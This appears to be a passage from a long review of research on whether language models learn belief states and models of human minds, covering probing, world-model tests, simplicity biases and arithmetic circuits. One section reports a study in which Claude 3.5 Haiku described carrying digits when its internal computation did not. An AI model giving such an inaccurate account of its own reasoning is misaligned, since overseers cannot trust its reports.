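The theory describes a perfect predictor, and Shai and colleagues tested whether a trained transformer contains the beliefs such a predictor would have. Their main experiment used an artificial process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, like a writer with three moods. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9. With probability 0.85 it emits the letter that belongs to the state it is entering, and with probability 0.075 each it emits one of the other two letters. They trained a four-layer transformer, with a residual stream of 64 numbers, to predict these letters without access to the states.

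A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new letter moves the point according to Bayes' rule. Because the same three updates apply repeatedly, the points that a perfect predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

To look for this pattern, the researchers calculated the correct belief b for each history and recorded the transformer's residual stream a at the same point. They then fitted the linear regression

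b ≈ Wa + c

and found a plane within the 64 dimensions where the points formed the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually in training and became more accurate as the loss fell. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the histories, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

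Mess3 leaves one ambiguity because its next-token probabilities determine the belief, just as the probability of "!" in the mood example is always 0.1 plus 0.7 times the belief in anger. Any transformer that predicts well must contain those probabilities by its last layer, so a probe could recover the belief from them alone. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. A predictor that starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to infer its position, and many different beliefs about that position imply the same next-token probabilities.

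The transformer represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² of 0.31). The full pattern appeared only in the combined residual streams of all the layers.

Shai and colleagues explain that a difference with no effect on the next token may affect a later one, so a predictor that discarded it would eventually do worse. This is a theorem about perfect prediction for recurrent networks, which read a text once and carry forward only a fixed set of numbers. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it might recompute what it needs later, and they offer the claim about transformers as a hypothesis. They also describe a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly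 but does not represent the beliefs linearly in its residual stream. The loss therefore does not require the geometry they found, but that geometry is evidence about the solutions that training tends to reach.

The 2024 experiments established only that a transformer has beliefs, not how it updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of beliefs to build up the pattern.

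### Several hidden states at once

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables, and a belief about all their combinations soon becomes too large to store. Five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, so a joint belief about them takes 242 numbers, while separate beliefs about each variable take only ten in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five artificial processes side by side, merged their outputs into single tokens with no visible parts, and trained a transformer on them. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's residual stream, close to the ten that separate beliefs need.

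They then replaced some tokens at random. An observer could not tell which tokens were genuine, so beliefs about the five processes became linked, and treating them as separate made predictions worse. The transformers still used only about ten dimensions early in training and added more later, as further training reduced the loss. If the same happens with text about people, a model might represent Rosa's anger and Dan's guilt separately before it learns how one depends on the other.

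Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied processes that respond to each other, as people do in conversation. They connected two small automata so that each took the other's output as its input, and trained a transformer on the combined sequence. Probes recovered a separate belief about each automaton almost perfectly. In the main experiment, replacing the belief about one automaton with a belief from a different history moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied, although this steering worked less well for some other processes.

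This is the clearest evidence that next-token training can produce separate, usable beliefs about interacting agents, but the agents had only a handful of internal states. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that one can describe any pair of linked sequences as two agents responding to each other, whatever produced them. An agent-like division inside a model therefore doesn't prove that the text came from agents, let alone from minds.

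Their results also suggest that leaving things out of a text can make it harder to model. An exact predictor needed eight dimensions when both automata were visible in one process, but about 22 when one was hidden, because it could no longer represent beliefs about each one separately. Human text often hides one side of an exchange, for example when somebody complains online about a quarrel at home.

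### Features that seem useless for the next token

Suppose Rosa's message begins "I waited for an". The next word is probably "hour" whether she is furious or tired, so a variable for her anger doesn't improve the prediction at that point. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) asked why training would still produce such a variable there. They divided the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts.

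*Direct learning* strengthens a feature because the feature helps predict the next token. *Pre-caching* strengthens it because later positions use it through attention, so working out at "an" that Rosa is angry can help predict the end of her message. *Circuit sharing* arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if machinery for detecting anger is useful at one position, the model runs it at others too.

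Rofin and colleagues measured these influences in a transformer trained on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which the legal moves depend on the positions of all the pieces. The transformer was never given the board, but probes could recover it from the transformer's internal numbers, more accurately for squares that affected the next legal moves than for squares that did not. For the irrelevant squares, direct learning had no measurable influence, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, which explains why the transformer represented these squares at all.

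To predict whole Othello games perfectly, a model would need to track every square whose state could matter later. The Othello model kept some of this information but represented it less reliably when it did not help predict the next move. By analogy, a language model may represent a character's grudge well in the sentence that reveals it but poorly in the pages before.

Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on simple children's stories, in some cases blocking the signal from later tokens that makes pre-caching possible. The blocked models had a much higher loss, 3.29 against 2.53. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so the missing signal mattered for something other than simple grammar. The researchers did not test whether it mattered for representing the characters' feelings.

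Rofin and colleagues could not retrain a large model, so they removed features one at a time from Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. The features with the most extreme ratios between the two effects, in either direction, were disproportionately about code and other formal material. The features that mattered more for later tokens were also less involved in predicting those tokens several steps ahead. They conclude that the model's apparent ability to look ahead comes mainly from neighbouring tokens requiring similar features, rather than from planning.

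### From artificial processes to human text

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs in six open language models already trained on ordinary data. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes, with no further training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Replacing the represented belief with another shifted the predictions towards those the new belief implied.

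The outputs of the largest of the six models were less impressive than the probe results, typically about as accurate as a rule that used only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also leave open whether the parts of a belief that do not affect the next letter influence later predictions. The experiment shows that language models can infer a hidden state in unfamiliar material, at least for processes chosen to be fairly predictable, but it used strings of F, Q and V rather than human text.

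*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary writing. Jerpelea had a language model generate the text and added one of eight directions to the model's internal numbers at every token. From one token to the next, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model from scratch to predict about 100 million tokens of this text, without access to the directions.

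A probe of the smaller model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The R² for the full belief was 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score came from recognising each direction's effect on the wording, and only a little from learning how the directions followed one another. Each token carried roughly 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence about the direction, thousands of times the average value calculated above for the distinction. A small model therefore learned only part of a hidden variable that was far more useful for prediction than many facts about a writer's mind would be. Models with more capacity and more text may do better.

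Nobody knows the correct hidden variables behind human-written text, so researchers have to search for belief-like patterns without an answer to check them against. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, the combined pattern predicted the next token better than any single feature did, as a real belief over several possibilities should. A causal intervention supported only one of the five, which seemed to concern whether the text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. *Stories in Space* (2026) comes closer to the mood example by defining a model's belief at each point of a story as a probability distribution over emotions such as happiness, anger and fear.

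The theory implies less about models that predict imperfectly, as all real language models do. How far they fall short of perfect prediction is unknown, because the measured loss is the sum of the entropy of human text and the model's divergence from the true distribution, and nobody has an independent figure for the entropy. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a full set of beliefs about natural language would need more dimensions than any residual stream has. A model therefore has to compress those beliefs, and the theory of perfect prediction does not determine what it should leave out.

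Even a perfect predictor would learn only as much about people as their writing reveals. In Jerpelea's experiment, an ideal observer that knew the exact probabilities of the model writing the text still named the wrong direction almost a quarter of the time. People reveal their states of mind unevenly and leave many thoughts out of their writing. If Rosa answers "It's fine." and never mentions the evening again, the best possible predictor may be only 60% sure that she was angry, and learning more would not lower its loss.

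## Does training favour simple machinery, and simple in what sense?

Many procedures can give the same predictions, and therefore the same prediction loss. A preference for simplicity could still determine which one training produces, and people on both sides of the dispute expect such a preference. Yudkowsky and Soares think an efficient predictor will usually avoid detailed simulation, while Kulveit thinks the simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to emulate whatever produced it. Both may be right, because a procedure can be simple by one measure and complex by another.

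### Short, fast or already half built

The description length of a procedure is the number of bits in the shortest program that carries it out. Its running time is the number of steps the program takes. The two can differ greatly, as in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A program that applies the rules a thousand times is short, because the rules fit in a few lines, but it is slow to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that an observer without time to run the program can learn to recognise the patterns that appear on the grid, such as "gliders" that travel across it. The observer also has to learn how fast each pattern moves and what happens when two collide. This catalogue of patterns is quicker to use than the rules but takes many more bits to write down.

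Similarly, a predictor of Rosa's reply to Dan could use a general model of human psychology to infer what she noticed, how she interpreted it, how she feels and what she is willing to say. Each step depends on the one before, so this takes many layers, but the same procedure would also work for Dan or a character in a novel. Alternatively, the predictor could use a shortcut that goes straight from the text to the reply, for example by making short answers more probable after an apology for a repeated lapse. This might take only one step, but it covers only one kind of situation.

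Suppose the psychological model takes 10 million bits to describe, and each shortcut takes 2,000 bits and covers one kind of situation. The shortcuts take fewer bits in total if there are fewer than 5,000 kinds of situation. For 100,000 kinds, they would take 200 million bits, twenty times as many as the psychological model, though each shortcut would still run faster than the model.

The number of bits a mechanism adds also depends on what the model has already learned. If a model can track which character holds which object, it may need few extra bits to track which character knows which fact. Finzi and colleagues define a version of their measure that counts only the bits needed on top of an existing model. But reuse doesn't always favour psychology. A list of angry words learned from film reviews would also help to predict Rosa, so a shortcut that used it would need fewer extra bits.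 Marks and colleagues rely on a claim about reuse when they argue that post-training draws on characters a model has already learned.

### When does a mechanism pay for itself?

The *minimum description length* principle combines the cost of a model with the quality of its predictions. It selects the model H that gives the smallest value of

total length = L(H) − log₂ P(data | H)

This is called a two-part code. L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the other term is the number of bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. For a language model, that other term is the prediction loss in bits, summed over the whole text.

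In the earlier example, distinguishing two moods saved 0.029 bits each time the distinction applied. If the machinery for it adds 10 million bits to the model, it saves as many bits as it adds after 10,000,000 / 0.029, or about 345 million uses. At one use per thousand tokens, that takes 345 billion tokens. The total length for 100 billion tokens would therefore be smaller without the machinery, but over ten trillion tokens the machinery would save 29 times as many bits as it adds.

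This calculation assumes that the model has no other way to get the same saving. If simple shortcuts already provide 0.02 of the 0.029 bits, the full mechanism saves only 0.009 more bits per use and needs about 1.1 billion uses to offset its added complexity. More text therefore favours general mechanisms, but good shortcuts raise the amount of text needed.

The two-part code sets no limit on running time. A simulation that took a century to predict one word would count as cheap if its description were short. Finzi and colleagues therefore consider only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, they take the program P* with the smallest total length and split that total in two:

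epiplexity = length of P*

time-bounded entropy = expected value of log₂ 1/P*(data)

Epiplexity measures how much structure a predictor with limited computation can learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy measures the apparent randomness that remains for that predictor. The output of a good random-number program has very little epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, because no fast predictor can find the pattern, even though a short program produced the output.

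A tighter time limit can make the best program longer. Finzi and colleagues tested this with a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of on-or-off cells. They trained some transformers to predict the final row directly and others to write out the intermediate rows first. With little computation, direct prediction worked better, and those models learned more structure as their compute budget grew. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out the rows suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity, a measure of learned structure, dropped, probably because these models had learned to apply the short rule.

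Finzi and colleagues expect this drop to be unusual, because they think more computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data rather than a simple underlying rule. Using published figures on how loss falls with model size and data, they estimated that text contains more epiplexity than the same number of tokens of images or video. These estimates suggest that the best predictor of human writing for a given amount of compute is large, and gets larger as compute grows. If so, "simple machinery" can only mean machinery that is simpler than the alternatives. But epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its content, so a large value could come from a model of minds or from a long list of shortcuts.

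### What gradient descent prefers

Gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is only the second part of the two-part sum. A model has all its weights from the start, and the loss includes no penalty for using more of them. Every token goes through every layer, so a model that finishes a computation early uses just as much compute. Any preference for simple machinery has to come from the architecture, the starting weights or the path training takes.

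There is good evidence that training favours simple functions in small networks. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied functions that take seven bits and return one. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and choosing among them at random would do no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the function they had to learn was simple.

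To find out why, the researchers gave networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. The probability of a function f fell roughly exponentially with its complexity K:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants, and K depends on how much a standard compression method can shorten the list of the function's 128 outputs. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, but according to the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), the bias toward simple functions exactly cancels this growth. Training preserved this bias, as gradient descent arrived at each function about as often as random sampling would if it kept only the weights that fit the training data.

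Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias towards simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered networks could still fit the training data, but they made more errors on new inputs when the target was simple. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. The bias is therefore probably a cause of the good performance.

These were small networks learning functions of seven bits, so the result may not carry over to language models. Even if it does, K measures the complexity of a function's outputs, not of the machinery that computes them. The two ways of predicting the pupil who never carries give identical answers, so they have the same K. A bias based on K can favour a regular pattern over an arbitrary table, but it cannot favour human methods over other methods that give the same results.

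A preference for simple functions can also lead a network to the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a simple solution that appears to work is probably relying on shortcuts, meaning superficial features of the data. Such a solution can do well on held-out examples from the same source but fail on examples from elsewhere. The paper proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts. If the network does well on a hard problem, the dataset probably contains one. Predicting people is a hard problem, so by this argument we should suspect the simplest successful predictor of relying on shortcuts.

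Networks may also learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol determined the probabilities for the next. They gave a transformer an incomplete table of these probabilities. The transformer first learned to look up the entries it had and to guess the rest from how common each symbol was. Later it learned to estimate the missing entries from earlier transitions in the sequence. The program that generated the data never used this method, because it had the complete table.

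By analogy, a language model might first learn that angry words follow angry words and only later learn to infer a grudge. Whether it learns to infer the grudge depends on how much doing so would reduce the loss that remains after it learns the first pattern.

### Replacing a hundred steps with a few layers

Given a light switch and a list of 100 instructions, each either "flip" or "do nothing", a person would probably go through the list in order, keeping track of whether the switch is on or off. A transformer with twelve layers cannot give each instruction its own layer, but it can use attention to count all the flips at once and then check whether the total is odd.

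In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied such replacements for step-by-step computation. An automaton is a system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them, like the switch. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. They proved that every automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of that length.

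The network combines changes instead of tracking states. It works out the joint effect of each pair of instructions, then of each group of four, then of eight, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 instructions, because 2⁷ is 128. Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. For example, a transformer needs only two layers to track someone walking left and right in a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the walk is.

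Liu and colleagues then tested whether training produces shortcuts. For 19 automata, they trained transformers with between one and sixteen layers to give the automaton's state after each of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences, though training was unstable and some runs failed. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, so they could not have memorised every possible one. In the corridor task, some attention patterns matched those in the theoretical solution.

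The learned shortcuts were fragile. On the switch task, accuracy fell when flips were more or less frequent than in training, and it fell sharply on longer lists. This is probably because the networks counted the flips but had not learned which unusual totals were odd. An older type of network that updates its state after each input stayed perfectly accurate in these tests. Liu and colleagues also got perfect accuracy from transformers they trained to write out the intermediate states while attending mainly to recent ones.

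Such a shortcut can still contain the right state. If Rosa's moods were the states of an automaton, a transformer could compute her mood after every message without passing through her earlier moods in order. On messages like those it was trained on, it would track her mood correctly by a different method from hers. The evidence therefore counts much more against a model using human methods than against it tracking mental states. The evidence is also indirect, because Liu and colleagues mostly trained their networks on the states themselves, which a language model is never given.

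### Routes without a map and orbits without gravity

Two studies by Keyon Vafa and his collaborators tested whether training on sequences produces a model of the world that generated them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each sequence gave a ride's start and destination, then directions such as "north" or "south-west". One training set contained shortest routes, another the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed, and the third random walks.

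All the transformers did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and a probe could recover the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

However, predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and gives every column the same probability will predict legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

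They therefore added a stricter test, which checks whether two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, allow the same continuations. A true map would score 1, but the model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained impossible streets, some of which would have had to pass over others. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors did not explain the impossible streets.

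The failures mattered when the taxi had to take a detour. When the researchers overrode 1% of the turns chosen by the shortest-route model, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to about two thirds. When they overrode 10%, it fell below a tenth.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned to planets. They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the positions of the planets. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law also gives the force between a planet and its sun:

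F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the transformer further on examples of these forces. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have picked up the rule easily, but its predictions were poor. They then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law implied by its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

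The force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, so training to predict positions did little to make the transformer represent that mass. This made the force test harder and may explain part of the failure, but it does not easily explain why three of the five laws left out distance, which the transformer could have computed from the positions. The test also measures what a model learns readily from new examples, so it could miss structure that the model represents but does not use in the new task.

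In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues took a model trained on Othello and trained it further to reconstruct the board. When it got the board wrong, the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the real one. Across several kinds of network, models were more likely to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. A model predicting Rosa's words could similarly treat hurt and indignation alike when both lead to the same next word, even if they lead to different behaviour a week later.

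### More varied data, larger models and harder tasks

Defenders of mind models can reply that these shortcuts come from narrow training. A model that meets enough different situations, has enough capacity and is penalised enough when its shortcuts fail should eventually learn the structure those situations share. The taxi study offers some support for this, since the model trained on random walks handled detours much better than the others.

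Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the taxi models and reached a very different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They found an internal variable for almost every intersection and tested whether the model used it. In each test, the taxi was one move from its destination, and they changed the model's internal numbers to represent a neighbouring intersection from which a different move would reach the same destination. In 93% of the 200 scenes they used to tune the method, the model then chose the right move for the new location. It never chose that move without the change, and it did so in only 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection.

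They also compared the models trained on different routes:

| Training routes | Intersections that can be read reliably | Streets recovered by a probe | Success with forced detours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The detours in this comparison were severe. At each move, the taxi had a 75% chance of being forced to take the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

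The random-walk model also had the most training data, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million for the shortest routes and 1.7 billion for the altered ones. But quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the model trained on altered routes was much larger than the shortest-route model and had fourteen times as much data, yet did little better. In random walks, a taxi enters the same intersection from many directions and leaves it in many others. A single map covers all these cases, whereas a list of separate rules for them would be very long.

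If the random-walk model had a good map, its impossible streets need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues found that it stored 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns, with 90% of the variation in only 244 dimensions. On long rides that were still far from their destination, the signal for the true intersection weakened and the noise grew, so the model could act as if it were at a different intersection. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. Their results also undermine the test based on pairs of routes, because 94 of the 146 pairs they inspected failed it even though the model had located both routes at the correct shared intersection in all 146.

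A model can therefore behave as if it lacks a map when it has one but uses it unreliably. This applies to the random-walk model but not to the other two, which had poor internal maps as well as poor results.

Such a map can develop from something simpler. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller random-walk model through training. It first grouped intersections by their legal moves and only later learned to tell individual intersections apart, while the groups largely remained. The large model grouped intersections in the same way, so when it confused two in the same group, its next turn was usually still legal. Here, grouping states by their legal moves was an early stage of learning the map, whereas in Othello it looked like a substitute for knowing the board.

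Size has a less consistent effect. The smaller model had the same 48 layers as the large one and a residual stream about a quarter as wide, yet it made fewer illegal turns and succeeded on 77.5% of rides with forced detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) likewise reports that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task but adding width made almost no difference. This fits the idea that having too few computational steps pushes transformers towards shortcuts.

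Scale helped language models only modestly in an earlier test by Vafa and colleagues, which used puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, accuracy on fully specified puzzles rose from 85% to 98%. A second task required the models to recognise when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible and so allowed the same further clues. Scores on that task rose only from 0.18 to 0.25. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on the second task. These models all date from 2024 or earlier. The taxi results are also a reason not to conclude from these scores alone that the models had no representation of the seats.

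Changing the task can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction* trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In the comparison by Beckmann and colleagues, this let a probe recover 94.8% of streets, up from 81.9%. Finzi and colleagues changed only the order of the data. They trained some models on chess games with the final position after the moves, where a simple calculation gives it, and others with the position first, so that the model had to infer how the game got there. The harder order produced a higher loss but more epiplexity, and the models trained on it were later better at judging which side was ahead. With small computing budgets the difference disappeared, probably because both groups of models learned only surface patterns.

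Variety in the training data therefore favours a general mechanism only when that mechanism improves predictions across the varied cases and shortcuts do not. The orbit model was trained on ten million different solar systems but did not learn a general law of force, because it could predict the planets' positions without one.

Simple shortcuts fail on some human text. If a story reveals that Dan was in hospital but Rosa doesn't know it, a shortcut from "hospital" to sympathy will predict the wrong reply from her. How strongly training favours representing Rosa's beliefs depends on how often such cases occur and how badly the available shortcuts handle them. People usually complain when a friend keeps them waiting, whatever they believe about the reason, so a shortcut from lateness to complaint can be right for long stretches of text.

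## Do language models work things out by human methods?

Most people add 36 and 59 on paper the way they learned at school. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. These steps are well known, unlike those behind a reply like Rosa's, so researchers can check whether a model goes through them.

### Adding without carrying

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, does this sum in a single pass through its layers. A single neuron in such a model often has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a replacement network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features. Few of these features are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers used the network to draw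 a graph of how the features affected one another, then tested the graph by changing features in the original model.

The model took two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for a total near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activating a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together these determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry, since its estimate of the size determines the tens digit. People also know single-digit sums by heart, so the model shares one step of the school method, but the rest of its procedure is different.

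When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the explanation was false. They attribute this to the model having learned to explain sums and to add them separately. It learned to explain them by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights gave better answers. People who explain this sum usually mention carrying, so the false explanation was a good prediction of what a person would write.

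The model also uses its machinery for last digits in tasks that few readers would think of as addition. In one test, it had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which shows that the feature contributes to the answer.

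### Clock hands or a bag of heuristics?

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained assistant. Two other studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which are base models, so their way of adding must come from next-token prediction. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that these models and Llama 3.1 represent a number a by its size and its position on four dials:

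a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A dial with period T goes round once every T numbers. On the ten-number dial, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the hundred-number dial, they are at 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. That dial would be enough by itself if it were exact, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the ten-number dial, so a little noise would give the wrong answer.

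Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. To test whether the models use the dials, they gave a model a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the model's internal numbers at that position with a fitted pattern for the right number, built from its size and the four dials. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they copied over the entire residual stream. Deleting the dimensions that hold the pattern harmed the model's addition about as much as deleting everything at that position.

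Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages of addition in GPT-J. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brings the patterns for both numbers to the last position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the pattern for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the middle stage combines the angles. They suspect it uses a rule from school trigonometry, cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

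Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion by studying individual neurons. When a version of Llama 3 is given 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more probable. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as both numbers being odd. Many neurons each raise the probability of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most probable answer, though none of them computes it alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that the models neither follow a single algorithm nor recall memorised sums.

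The researchers found the important neurons by replacing each one's activity with its activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and measuring how far the probabilities moved towards that sum's answer. The model could answer correctly when they left about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer unchanged and set the others to their average values. They could match 91% of these 200 or so neurons per layer to a simple rule.

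The two studies agree on much of the machinery. In both, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the last position, and the later feed-forward layers produce the answer. The studies describe this machinery at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a heuristic, and it could do this by reading the ten-number dial. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons in terms of the dials, they preserved about 75% of the performance.

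They still disagree about whether there is one coherent procedure. Heuristics unrelated to the dials could account for the remaining 25%, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods used at once. The dials mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models. They also described GPT-J's number representations less well when the task was to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5. Claude's two paths fit either account, since a last digit is a position on the ten-number dial and "near 92" is a range.

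None of the three studies found a model carrying a 1, but this may be due as much to how the models read numbers as to how they reason. These models read 36 as a single token, so they have no columns to line up. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma 2 reads each digit as a separate token, so it must need further steps. They also point out that decimal digits themselves work like dials, because the units digit repeats every ten numbers. The models differ most clearly from the school method in that they work on the size and the last digit in parallel, while a pupil works from right to left. Transformers learned similar replacements for step-by-step computation in the toy tasks described earlier.

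### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues also found steps that a person would recognise. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, whereas a model that only improvised would look for a rhyme when it reached the end of that line.

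These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose different words in the middle of the line, leading up to "habit" instead. They inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. When they varied the position of the change in one poem, it had an effect only at the line break.

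Many poets choose a rhyme and then write towards it, so this planning is good evidence of a human method. It also suggests how a model can predict verse that took its writer many attempts, since the model can represent several candidate words at a single token. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. Rofin and colleagues concluded that planning explains little of Gemma 2's apparent ability to look ahead, so planning may be limited to texts where a later word strongly constrains the earlier ones.

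In a second case, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a person would usually do in two steps, thinking of Texas and then of Austin. Features for Texas were active in the model, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model therefore used the intermediate fact. It also had connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so one pass contained both the two-step method and a shortcut.

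These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs covered only a small part of what the model did. The examples show that human-like steps can occur in a model, but not how common they are.

### A workspace for unspoken words

Anthropic's researchers later looked for such intermediate steps more systematically, guided by global workspace theory, a theory of human cognition. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, most of them outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. People can then put it into words, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that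 Claude models contain a small set of representations with similar functions.

They found them with a tool that they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

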